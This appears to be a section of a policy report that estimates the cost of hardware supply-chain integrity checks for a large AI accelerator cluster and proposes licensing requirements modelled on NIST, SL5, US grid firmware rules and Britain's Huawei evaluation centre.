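An AI company buying for itself can't use the program's guaranteed supply. DMEA's contracts are for US government users, and Chesebrough describes guaranteed access for the Department of Defense and its contractors. An AI company with a defense contract might get access for that work, but not for an ordinary commercial cluster. Without that access, a company could hire an accredited factory as a normal customer and negotiate its own custody rules. That would help only if the company designed its own chips and they could be made with an older process.

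The example cluster is also too small to support its own production line, so its operator has no more reason to build a factory than the Department of Defense had. Each Blackwell accelerator has two large dies, so the cluster needs 201,600 dies. If each wafer yielded 50 good dies (an assumed figure), TSMC would need about 4,000 wafers. That is about eight days of output for a factory running at the Defense Science Board's minimum of 500 wafers a day.

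The Trusted Foundry program is good evidence that a commercial plant can make trusted chips, without the need for a separate factory. IBM and GlobalFoundries added custody records, clearances and audits to factories that kept serving commercial customers, and the arrangement continued after IBM sold its chip business to GlobalFoundries. The program isn't evidence about the newest plants, because the Defense Department lost its leading-edge supplier in 2015 and in 2023 was accrediting a 12-nanometer process.

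That lag probably has more to do with money than with security. The GAO and the Defense Science Board both found that the Defense Department's orders were too small to influence the industry. Participants in the National Academies workshop also pointed to the near-total loss of US capacity to make the most advanced chips. Nvidia, by contrast, is one of TSMC's largest customers, so TSMC would have to take a request from it seriously.

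Nvidia would still need a reason to ask. In CISA's *Mitigating ICT Supply Chain Risks with Qualified Bidder and Manufacturer Lists* (2021), a task force of government and industry members noted that manufacturers prefer to use one design and process for all customers because special versions raise costs. But if a manufacturer adopts a security control for its whole production, every buyer benefits.

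For accelerators, asking for custody records and independent audits that cover all of Nvidia's production therefore looks more realistic than asking for a special trusted batch, which an attacker could also target more easily.

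## What would the checks cost in money and time?

Checking the example cluster would probably cost between $8 million and $28 million if no check delays the start of service. That is at most about 0.5% of the cost of the equipment. If the checks kept the whole cluster idle for one day, the operator could lose another $19 million.

The rental prices and the cost of building a data center come from published sources. The prices of the checks are guesses, which an operator should replace with quotes from suppliers.

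### The price of the cluster

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure "costs about $50 billion". At that rate, the example cluster, whose racks draw 168 megawatts, would cost about $8.4 billion, presumably including buildings, power and cooling. If two-thirds of that pays for racks, network and storage (a guess), the equipment costs $5.6 billion, or about $4 million per rack. Huang's figure is round, so a real contract could differ considerably.

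### Five layers of checks

The estimate assumes that an engineer costs $300,000 a year, a technician costs $100 an hour and a compute tray costs $150,000.

| Layer | Other assumptions | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed and escorted shipping | 175 truckloads of eight racks, with an escort at $5,000–$20,000 each; seals, trackers and labor at $300–$1,000 per rack | $1.3M | $4.9M |
| Platform certificates and acceptance tests | $20–$100 for each of 37,800 compute and switch trays; 2–6 years of engineers' time | $1.4M | $5.6M |
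| Attestation, first year | Software at $20–$100 per tray; 5–12 engineers; ten independent firmware reviews at $50,000–$200,000 each | $2.8M | $9.4M |
| Board inspection of 300 compute trays | 8–24 technician hours per tray; damage to 1–5% of the trays; $0.5M–$2M for X-ray equipment and cameras | $1.2M | $5.0M |
| Destructive analysis of three accelerators | 1,000–5,000 microscope hours each at $200 an hour; one tray written off for each accelerator | $1.1M | $3.5M |
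| Total, rounded | | $8M | $28M |

The shipping figure is based on moving the racks by road from an integrator on the same continent. Air freight would add handovers and probably a second escort team.

Software is a large uncertainty in the second layer. Diamond and colleagues warned in 2022 that their guide included proof-of-concept tools that were not yet commercial products, and told adopters to expect "gaps and challenges". Some of those tools may be finished products by now, but an operator would still need engineers to connect them to its inventory and alert systems.

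Most of the cost of attestation recurs every year because staff have to keep up with firmware updates. The operator pays for the other four layers mainly at delivery, though spare parts and repairs will need some of the same checks.

Inspecting a sample of 300 trays gives a 95% chance of finding tampering that affects 1% of all trays. The inspectors' time costs $800 to $2,400 per tray. Accidental damage costs more, because a 1–5% chance of ruining a $150,000 tray adds an average of $1,500 to $7,500 per tray inspected.

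The laboratory budget wouldn't cover a complete examination of a chip. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on their newest chip, 5,000 hours is enough to image about a sixth of an 800-square-millimeter die. Imaging both dies of one Blackwell accelerator would take about 60,000 hours and cost $12 million. Examining accelerators that failed burn-in would save the price of a tray, but those wouldn't be a random sample of the delivery.

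Nobody knows how much these checks reduce the risk, so it is hard to say whether they are good value. Booth and colleagues recommended studying physical tests in particular factories and uses so that buyers could compare costs with benefits. They also cited an estimate that counterfeiting costs legitimate electronics makers about $100 billion a year, but that figure doesn't cover buyers' losses. If tampering would cost the operator $1 billion (an assumed figure), spending $28 million on checks would break even if it lowered the probability of tampering by 2.8 percentage points.

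### What one idle day costs

The cost of a delay is the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours of delay and the price of an accelerator-hour. Delaying 100,800 accelerators by one day loses about 2.4 million accelerator-hours.

GMI Cloud lists GB200 racks, the type in the example cluster, from $8.00 per accelerator-hour. At that price, a day with the cluster idle costs $19.4 million. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a similar median price of $7.99 for renting a B200, a related Blackwell accelerator, without a commitment. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a higher B200 price of $9.52 for late November but does not name the index it comes from.

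These prices suit someone who needs a replacement at short notice, but few customers would pay them for 100,800 accelerators over several years. Sarı's median price for the newer B300 is $9.32 without a reservation and $5.02 when customers reserve capacity in advance, although the two medians come from different groups of providers.

Contracts for whole data centers offer another comparison. IREN, which builds and runs AI data centers, recently signed a five-year contract at $22 million per megawatt per year and a shorter one at more than $40 million, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. For the example cluster, those rates would be about $4.19 and $7.61 per accelerator-hour.

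| How to value the delay | Per accelerator-hour | One idle day |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on the $5.6 billion of equipment | $0.38–$0.60 | $0.9M–$1.5M |
| The $8.4 billion building cost spread over five years | $1.90 | $4.6M |
| IREN's five-year contract | $4.19 | $10.1M |
| IREN's shorter contract, at $40 million | $7.61 | $18.4M |
| GMI Cloud's list price for GB200 racks | $8.00 | $19.4M |
| EconoTimes' B200 price | $9.52 | $23.0M |

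The interest figure uses the 6–9.5% that IREN paid on its recent loans for accelerators. It suits an operator whose customer contract starts on acceptance and runs for a fixed term, because a delay then postpones revenue without reducing it. The figure is probably still too low, because the contract also ends later, when the accelerators are worth less.

If an operator permanently loses the revenue from machines that are left off, the savings on running costs offset little of that loss. IREN's cloud business reported a gross margin of 86% before depreciation, so its running costs were only about 14% of revenue.

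A day may be worth more than any of these prices to an AI developer racing a competitor. The developer also might not find another cluster to rent. Only 15% of the B200 listings in Sarı's November data had confirmed availability, although this is a share of catalog entries, not of accelerators.

The operator should use current prices, whichever method it chooses. Sarı's median hourly price for the newest group of accelerators rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because the models on offer changed.

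### Fitting the checks around burn-in

Suppose 20 racks arrive each day, so delivery takes 70 days, and each rack spends seven days in burn-in. The operator can do much of the checking during burn-in.

| Check | When it can happen | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and tracking records | At the loading dock | Minutes per rack |
| Platform certificates | Before burn-in, with all the trays in a rack tested at once | About an hour per rack |
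| Attestation | When machines restart before and after burn-in | Little, if the software works |
| Board inspection | With the tray switched off and out of the rack | None for the cluster if spare trays fill the gaps |
| Destructive analysis | In a laboratory during burn-in and afterward | None, unless the operator waits for the result |
| Closed trial run | During burn-in, with outside networks disconnected | Any days beyond burn-in |

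A machine can't run the certificate test during burn-in, because the servers in Diamond and colleagues' project had to boot a separate operating system for it. Losing one hour on every rack would cost about $0.8 million at GMI Cloud's price.

Board inspection needs more planning. A random sample of 300 trays would come from about 270 racks. If all those racks stood idle for three days, the lost time would be worth about $11 million, more than twice the high estimate for the inspection itself. Keeping the racks running without the sampled trays would reduce the loss to about $0.7 million. Spare trays could prevent most of the remaining loss, provided they go through the same checks.

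For destructive analysis, one microscope running around the clock would need about 42 days to complete 1,000 hours of imaging and 208 days to complete 5,000. The operator would have to start using the cluster before the laboratory finished, or pay several laboratories to share the work.

A closed trial run adds almost no cost during burn-in, which would happen anyway. Extending it from seven days to 14 would cost about $135 million at GMI Cloud's price. The extra week would raise the chance of catching the implant in the earlier example, which transmits only once, from about 4% to 8%. The operator could recover some of the cost by giving the disconnected cluster useful work that doesn't involve a valuable model.

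If a training run needs all 1,400 racks, technicians can inspect the first racks while the rest are still arriving, so only checks on the final deliveries can delay the start. But if the operator rents out each group of racks as soon as it is ready, every extra hour of checks costs revenue.

Large projects also face delays that the checks don't cause. IREN calls the last stage, when staff install the accelerators, pull fiber and test whole clusters, the most complex part of the job. It expects one expansion to reach full revenue only in early 2027, mainly because of customers' design changes and supplier timing. A good time to open some trays for inspection is when a missing switch has already stopped work on a row of racks. But a customer who asks for new security features late in the project could cause the same kind of delay as those design changes.

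### The cost of false alarms

A single false alarm is usually cheap. Suppose a technician spends eight hours on a tray that stays out of service for three days. The labor costs $800 and the four idle accelerators cost about $2,300, for a total of about $3,100. At that rate, the 88 false BMC alarms from the earlier example would cost about $270,000. If 1,008 failed accelerators were replaced and each replacement caused a certificate mismatch, resolving the mismatches would cost about $3.1 million.

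The operator's response can make false alarms much more expensive. Taking the whole rack out of service each time would raise the cost of the 88 alarms to about $3.7 million. Stopping the cluster for one day to investigate would cost $19.4 million. If the operator instead rejected 88 compute trays and the manufacturer refused a refund, the loss would be $13.2 million.

Chip analysis also produces false alarms. Reviewing the roughly 300,000 suspicious cells from one large die would take 5,000 hours at one minute each, and would cost $500,000 if a technician at $100 an hour could do it.

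Before delivery, an operator should agree with the manufacturer on who pays for these investigations and how quickly replacement trays must arrive. It should also decide which results justify stopping a tray, a rack or the whole cluster.

### Inspecting every tray

The cost of board inspection rises quickly with sample size. The figures below include all five layers, at the same price per tray. They are based on an assumed one set of inspection equipment for 300 trays, two sets for 2,845 and ten for the full delivery.

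| Compute trays inspected | Cost of all five layers | Technician hours for inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $8M–$28M | 2,400–7,200 |
| 2,845 | $14M–$55M | 22,760–68,280 |
| 25,200 | $69M–$293M | 201,600–604,800 |

Inspecting everything would bring the total cost to between 1.2% and 5.2% of the equipment's price. More than half of the inspection budget would go to replacing the 252 to 1,260 trays that inspectors would damage, and the replacements would need inspection too.

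Finishing the checks within the 70-day delivery period would require 360 to 1,080 technicians, each working eight hours every day. With only 100 technicians, the checks would take 252 days even at the faster estimated pace. If the whole cluster waited for the checks to finish, it would stand idle for about 180 days after the last delivery, at a cost of roughly $3.5 billion, which no operator would accept.

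Photographing boards at the factory, before workers fit the cooling plates, would be much cheaper. At 15 minutes per board, the labor for 25,200 boards would cost about $630,000, plus the cameras and software. Combining the photographs with sealed racks and a small sample of opened trays would probably be a better use of money than opening every tray.

The most important assumption is how many days the checks keep the whole cluster idle. Doubling every price in the $28 million estimate would add only as much as about a day and a half of delay at GMI Cloud's price. If a delay costs the operator only interest, the same increase would equal 19 to 31 days of delay, and the prices of the checks would matter more.

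### Costs that don't depend on the number of trays

Some parts have no published reference values, so engineers have to ask each manufacturer what the device measures, obtain the values and test them. If this took two months of an engineer's time for each of ten types of part, it would cost $500,000, or about $360 per rack for the example cluster and $50,000 per rack for a buyer with ten racks. A manufacturer may also refuse to provide the values, and the operator would still have paid for the engineer's time.

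Design changes must start years before the purchase, so the operator has to budget for them early. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the slowest work is already done. Suppose a new security feature takes 100 engineers two years. At $300,000 a year each, their work would cost $60 million, not counting any extra manufacturing cost or lost performance. That would add about $600 to each accelerator if the example cluster's operator paid for it alone, or $60 if the manufacturer spread the cost over a million accelerators. Several large customers asking for the same feature would have a better chance of getting it at a reasonable price.

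Strict requirements can also leave the operator with fewer suppliers. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for lists of approved manufacturers and, where feasible, a diverse supply base, which can conflict. With each additional manufacturer, the operator has to maintain another set of reference values and tools. But if only one company can provide certificates and signed reports for every part, it has little reason to offer a discount. A 1% price increase on $5.6 billion of equipment would cost $56 million, twice the high estimate for all five layers of checks.

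## What could a license require, and how would compliance be shown?

No jurisdiction appears to require AI data centers to pass hardware integrity checks as a condition of a license. A government that wanted to could take much of the wording from existing security standards, but it would have to set most of the numerical requirements itself.

### What the law asks of operators now

The US law closest to such a license covers military suppliers. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defense act that became law on December 18, 2025, requires the secretary of defense to develop a security framework for the department's AI systems and write it into purchasing rules. The framework must cover tampering by adversaries and supply-chain risks, including counterfeit parts. Its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's national security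 systems.

These rules will bind only companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Department of Defense. It is also unclear how far they will reach into hardware. The law covers an AI system and "all associated components", but its examples are source code, model weights, algorithms, data and evaluation software. Accelerators could count as components, though the text doesn't name them.

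Congress set no deadline for putting the framework into effect. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the department owed Congress a status update by June 16, 2026, and that its existing cybersecurity certification for contractors, which began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act, took years to finalize. The secretary must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, and a civilian regulator would probably have to do the same.

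*Article 55* of the EU AI Act applies to private companies whether or not they sell to a government. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty falls on the model's provider, which may rent its accelerators from someone else.

Providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duty to protect their models adequately. According to the EU AI Act site's summary, Commitment 6 of the code extends this duty over the model's whole lifecycle. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* describes the aim as preventing unauthorized release, access or theft. A regulator could argue that protection isn't adequate if nobody checked the firmware before loading the weights. But the article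 that sets the duty doesn't mention firmware or say where the hardware should come from, so a provider could argue that protection is adequate without that check.

In the US, NIST is developing more specific guidance. It published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), on July 27 and took comments until September 25. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers and offers basic recommendations. NIST guidance doesn't bind private companies unless a law or contract refers to it.

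### The SL5 standard as a starting text

The closest thing to a ready-made condition is the draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 and updated on June 4. They wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls with blanks for each organization to fill in. An overlay fills some of the blanks and adds instructions. Three of the controls deal directly with delivered hardware:

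- **SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance.** The operator tests a sample of accelerators. It confirms that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.
- **SR-10, inspection.** The operator physically inspects critical components before first use and periodically afterward, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.
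- **SR-11, authenticity.** The operator has procedures to keep counterfeits out, buys from lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers, and reports any counterfeits it finds.

The acceptance assessment checks whether security features work as the manufacturer promised. If Nvidia left out a feature or built it badly, every unit would have the same fault, and testing a sample of ten would almost certainly reveal it. But the sample would probably miss a handful of altered accelerators, and an accelerator with a hardware trojan could pass all three tests.

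Thiergart and colleagues set no sample size for this assessment, and they don't say how many components to physically inspect or how often. They do give figures for similar details elsewhere, such as rescreening staff every 13 to 18 months, depending on the person's access. Under the current draft, an operator could X-ray one of 25,200 compute trays and claim to comply.

Six of the nine supply-chain controls in the draft also call for organizations to apply NIST SP 800-161, a guide to managing supply-chain risk. That is convenient for a company that wants to improve its practices, but a regulator would have trouble enforcing it because a guide leaves choices to the reader. An inspector can't easily fail an operator that read the guidance and chose differently.

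SP 800-53 has the same weakness as legal text, since its control on purchasing leaves a blank where the organization writes in which methods it will use. The control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SR-5*, suggests tamper-evident packaging, controlled distribution and "blind" buys that hide the customer's identity. It is in NIST's low, moderate and high baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems of increasing importance.

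FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, is looser still. Its *Supply Chain Risk* (2026) asks providers to "persistently identify, review, and mitigate potential supply chain risks". The controls it cites include SR-5, but not SR-10 on inspection or SR-11 on authenticity.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and recording where accelerator and management networks need different controls. Basing a license on this approach would save years of drafting, provided the regulator sets the details that the baseline leaves open instead of leaving them to the operator.

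A license would bind the operator but not Nvidia or a contract manufacturer, so the suppliers' duties would have to go into purchase contracts. Under the SL5 draft, operators write the security features and the right to test before acceptance into the contract, and suppliers pass the requirements down to their own subcontractors. A license could require those clauses for equipment ordered after a certain date. Applying them to equipment already on order would be much harder, because the operator would have little bargaining power.

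### Firmware checks on the US power grid

US electric utilities already have to verify some of their firmware. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The current rule on software changes is CIP-010-4. FERC approved its successor in March 2026 as part of *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The new version takes effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

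The successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, requires a utility to verify who supplied firmware and that the file is intact before installing it on its more important systems. This applies only "when the method to do so is available" from the source. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Supply Chain Cyber Security Requirement in Depth* (2019) quotes the same exception from an earlier version of the rule.

Alrich (2020), in *Advice on CIP-010-3 R1.6*, explains that the requirement doesn't oblige a utility to take extraordinary measures to verify a patch if the supplier provides no easy way to do so, such as a signature or hash. That is fair to a small utility with an obscure device, but it gives the supplier no reason to start publishing hashes. The wording of a separate purchasing standard, CIP-013, is stricter. Alrich quotes its requirement to verify "all software and patches provided by the vendor", and points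 out that open-source software has no vendor.

NERC's *Software Integrity & Authenticity* describes the check as confirming that the software comes from a legitimate source and that nobody has modified it since. Malicious code that the supplier itself had signed would pass. The rule also concerns the file a utility is about to install, so compliance wouldn't show that the firmware already on a new device is genuine.

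FERC wasn't satisfied with the supply-chain rules either. *Order No. 912* (2025) gave NERC 18 months from September 2025 to close gaps in them. NERC (2026) was still consulting the industry in May. Power Magazine reports that, after industry pushback, FERC encouraged voluntary or centralized approaches instead of requiring utilities to validate the information vendors give them. AI operators would probably object to the same duty for the same reason, that hundreds of buyers would be repeating one another's work. A central body that checked each manufacturer's reference values once would answer most of that objection.

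Several details of the grid rules would carry over well to an AI license:

- Utilities have to look for unauthorized changes on their most important systems at least every 35 days, as far as the systems allow it.
- They keep evidence for three years.
- Barragan, in *Supply Chain Considerations*, advises recording the file name, the calculated hash, what it was compared with and the result. The person who downloads the file shouldn't be the one who approves the check.
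- NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) describes a separate network segment where staff can examine and fix a device before it joins the others.

The most important grid systems need a vulnerability assessment before they enter service, but a like-for-like replacement with a previously assessed configuration is exempt. This makes sense for finding known flaws, since two identical devices have the same ones. Copying the exemption into a license would be a mistake, because a replacement could have been tampered with even if the assessed device was not. For example, replacements for accelerators that failed burn-in could all enter the cluster unchecked because they were the same model.

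### Britain's Huawei evaluation center

Britain went much further with a single supplier. In 2010, Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, opened a center in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its products for British networks. Huawei paid for the center and gave it source code. From 2014, an oversight board chaired by a senior British intelligence official reported each year on the center's work.

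The center's staff could read Huawei's source code but struggled to show that it was the code in use. To do that, they had to compile it and get a file identical to the one Huawei shipped. Huawei's build process was too complicated and poorly controlled for this to work reliably. In its 2018 report, the oversight board said it could not be confident that the code the center had examined was the code running in British networks.

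The problem was the lack of reproducible builds, even though the review had full-time staff, government support and a supplier with strong commercial reasons to cooperate. A license that accepts independent firmware reviews should require the reviewer to compile the source and check that the resulting hash matches that of the supplied firmware.

The center found many serious defects. In the board's 2019 report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed them to poor engineering and did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. Deep review seems better at finding bad code than at determining whether someone meant harm.

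A license should say which changes to a product invalidate an earlier evaluation. In 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. US sanctions were forcing Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and the National Cyber Security Centre said it could no longer be confident of managing the risk in future products. Years of evaluation had covered only the old parts. An accelerator maker that moves to a new foundry or BMC supplier would cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

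### A possible condition in three tiers

Suppose a government licensed large AI facilities and the example cluster needed a license before it could run valuable models. The license could require automated checks on every unit, inspection of a random sample and laboratory analysis of a few chips.

| | Automated checks | Sample inspection | Deep analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every device that can sign a report or appears in a platform certificate | About 300 compute trays | A few chips of each model |
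| Evidence kept | Signed reports, challenges, reference values and parts lists | Photographs, X-rays, measurements and the record of how the trays were chosen | Microscope images and an explanation of each suspicious cell |
| Who verifies | An independent assessor, using its own copy of the reference values | The assessor, who picks the trays and watches the inspection | A government-approved laboratory |
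| After a failure | Isolate the device and keep model weights off it | Keep the tray as evidence and open others from the same shipment | Warn every buyer of that chip |
| When to repeat | After a repair or update, and every 35 days | For new deliveries and after warning signs | For a new chip version or foundry |
| If the manufacturer gives no reference | Temporary waiver with substitute checks | Compare trays within each batch | Compare chips with one another |

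The operator would pay the assessor, but the regulator should choose it. Thiergart and colleagues let a company's own security chief accredit its buildings, and they list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An assessor that depends on the operator for next year's contract has a similar conflict of interest.

### Automated checks on every unit

An assessor can verify most of this tier without touching the machines:

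1. The assessor sends every device a fresh challenge.
2. The operator collects the signed reports and the parts lists and forwards them.
3. The assessor compares the reports with the reference values, and the devices' identities with a list made at delivery.
4. The operator isolates every device that fails or doesn't answer.
5. The assessor signs the results and gives the regulator a hash of the evidence file.

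The regulator needs only the file's hash, which would expose any later change to the file. The operator can keep the file itself. A government shouldn't collect these files from every licensee in one database, because each would contain the firmware version of every device in the building, which would be very useful to an attacker.

The assessor needs to visit at least once. The TEE.fail attack showed that a valid report can come from an accelerator in another computer, so someone has to confirm which accelerator is in which tray when making the list.

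The license could require operators to keep the evidence until some years after they retire the equipment. Three years is too short, because the NSA's interception of the Syrian router became public at least four years after it happened, and an operator that learned of a similar case would want to check its own delivery records. Storage is no obstacle, since one round of reports from all 100,800 accelerators would take up about a gigabyte, assuming 10 kilobytes per report.

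#### Failures

If a license required every device to pass before the facility could open, the whole cluster would sit idle while technicians investigated the 88 false BMC alarms from the earlier illustration. The delay would tempt the operator to explain failures away.

It would be better to isolate the affected trays and let the rest run. The regulator could reserve stopping the whole cluster for evidence that the problem is widespread, such as confirmed tampering in trays from two different shipments. The operator should report confirmed tampering quickly, perhaps within 72 hours, as in the US government's proposed rule on Chinese chips, and should not face a penalty for reporting it.

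#### Updates and repairs

A rule that makes updating difficult could leave a cluster less secure. If every firmware update needed the assessor's approval first, operators would put off installing fixes for flaws that attackers were already using. For urgent fixes, the operator could check the manufacturer's signature, install the update at once and have the devices produce new reports within three days. For ordinary updates, the assessor would add the new reference values to its list before installation.

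After a repair, the operator would check the whole tray again before it rejoined the main network, even if the new part was the same model. The parts list would also need a signed update that refers to the repair ticket.

A BMC's measurement shows what it loaded when it last started, which complicates the regular 35-day check. To check 1,400 racks from a cold start every 35 days, the operator would have to power down 40 racks a day. At one hour each and $8 per accelerator-hour, that would cost about $8.4 million a year and repeatedly interrupt any training run that used the whole cluster. Restarting every rack once a year would cost about $0.8 million. The license could therefore require reports from running machines every 35 days and a cold start once a year, preferably during maintenance.

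#### Should these checks be mandatory?

There is a good case for a license to require platform certificates and attestation. These checks can catch altered firmware, relabeled accelerators and many swapped parts, which covers most documented tampering, and they leave evidence that an outsider can verify. For the example cluster, they would cost an estimated $4 million to $15 million in the first year, less than 0.3% of the price of the equipment.

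The strongest objection is that the rule would make every operator depend on the manufacturer. A government that required a pass from Nvidia's system would give one company some influence over who gets a license. A new chipmaker might also lose customers because it had not yet built an attestation service, even if its chips were sound. The regulator could reduce both problems by accepting any open attestation format and keeping its own copies of the reference values.

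On balance, this is the tier to make mandatory first. Nearly all the technology exists for servers and Nvidia's accelerators, though coverage of the rest of the rack is patchy.

### When a manufacturer supplies no reference values

Some of the example cluster's switch trays, data processing units and optical modules may not be able to produce a verifiable report. If the license required such a report from every device, perhaps no operator could comply, but if it included the grid's exception, manufacturers could avoid the rule by publishing nothing.

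A temporary waiver is a reasonable compromise. The operator would apply once for each type of part, with a letter from the manufacturer stating what the device can measure and when reference values will be available. Until then, the operator would have to do what it can without them:

- compare all devices of the same model and firmware version, and investigate any that differ
- have a technician read the flash memory of a random sample directly
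- encrypt the traffic that passes through the part
- keep the part's management connection on an isolated network

These substitutes leave gaps, so the license should record the part as waived instead of as a pass.

The waiver should also expire, perhaps after two years or when the operator next orders that type of part. The regulator could publish the list of parts with waivers, so buyers would see which manufacturers had not supplied reference values. This would put some pressure on Nvidia and its competitors, which want to sell to every licensed facility. It would have little effect on a maker of cheap cooling controllers with thousands of other customers, so the regulator would probably have to keep renewing a few waivers.

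### Inspection of a random sample

NIST's inspection control could become an enforceable rule if the regulator filled in its blanks. The rule could read, for example, "Before first use, the operator shall open and inspect 300 compute trays, which the assessor selects at random after delivery." The regulator would need to state openly that this sample is meant to catch tampering that affects at least 1% of the trays, because setting that threshold means deciding how much tampering the inspection may miss.

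The definition of failure matters as much as the sample size. If the inspection software wrongly flagged 4.4% of genuine boards, a clean delivery would produce about 13 alarms, and almost no operator would pass a rule that allowed no alarms. Failure should mean a difference that remains unexplained after the manufacturer has had a chance to produce a record of an approved substitution. After a failure, the operator would open the other trays from the same shipment.

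Spare parts need a different rule because random sampling works badly on small deliveries. If one tray in a delivery of 20 were altered, inspectors would have to open 19 to have a 95% chance of finding it. An operator could avoid this by buying most of its spares with the original order, so that they are part of the population the assessor samples. Later deliveries would go through the automated checks, and the operator would open any that arrived with a broken seal or a gap in the tracking record.

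NIST's control already allows inspections prompted by warning signs, such as changes in packaging, specifications, factory location or seller. Requiring inspections when those signs appear seems better than the periodic inspections in the SL5 draft. Each round of 300 inspections would probably ruin between 3 and 15 trays, and another person would have had access to the inside of every tray that goes back into service.

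The case for making sample inspection mandatory is less clear than for the automated checks. Sample inspection is the only one of the three tiers likely to find an extra component on a board, and it should catch a careless supplier. Knowing that inspectors will open 300 trays also gives suppliers a reason to comply. But if a spy altered six compute trays, inspecting 300 would have only about a 7% chance of including at least one of them. The detection methods are also unproven on boards this complex, and a regulator would struggle to find enough qualified inspectors.

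A government could at first require the inspection only for the first delivery of each rack model at each facility, and publish how many false alarms and damaged trays it caused. After inspections at a few large clusters, the government would have far better figures for deciding whether to continue.

### Deep analysis of a few chips

Requiring each operator to carry out laboratory analysis makes little sense. If an operator destroyed three randomly chosen accelerators to test them and found no alterations, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 63% of its accelerators were altered. Every operator would also have trouble getting the design file and would wait a long time for results.

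One thorough examination could reveal a changed mask to everyone who bought that version of the chip, so the analysis is worth more when many buyers share it. Ten licensees could split the estimated $12 million cost of examining one Blackwell accelerator and pay $1.2 million each. A government laboratory would also have a better chance of getting the design file, under a confidentiality agreement like the one Huawei accepted for its source code. If the manufacturer still refused, the laboratory could compare chips with one another, which could reveal a substituted chip but not a change present in all of them.

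The argument for requiring circuit inspection is that no other tier includes it, so a license without it would provide no evidence about hardware trojans. If the Defense Science Board is right that the newest chips are very hard to alter during manufacture, the money for inspection would be better spent on firmware review. But the board didn't test that judgment, and nobody else is likely to pay for such a test.

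The license could require only that the operator hand over a few chips when the regulator asks, chosen by the assessor from the delivered stock, and accept the results as applying to every chip of that model. The laboratory will often finish after the cluster has started work, so the license should also specify what happens if the laboratory finds a trojan. An operator can isolate 88 BMCs and carry on, but it can't do that with 100,800 accelerators. It might instead have to remove its most valuable AI models from the cluster, cap how fast data can leave the building, or switch the cluster off, and the operator and its lenders would want to know which before they spent $8.4 billion.
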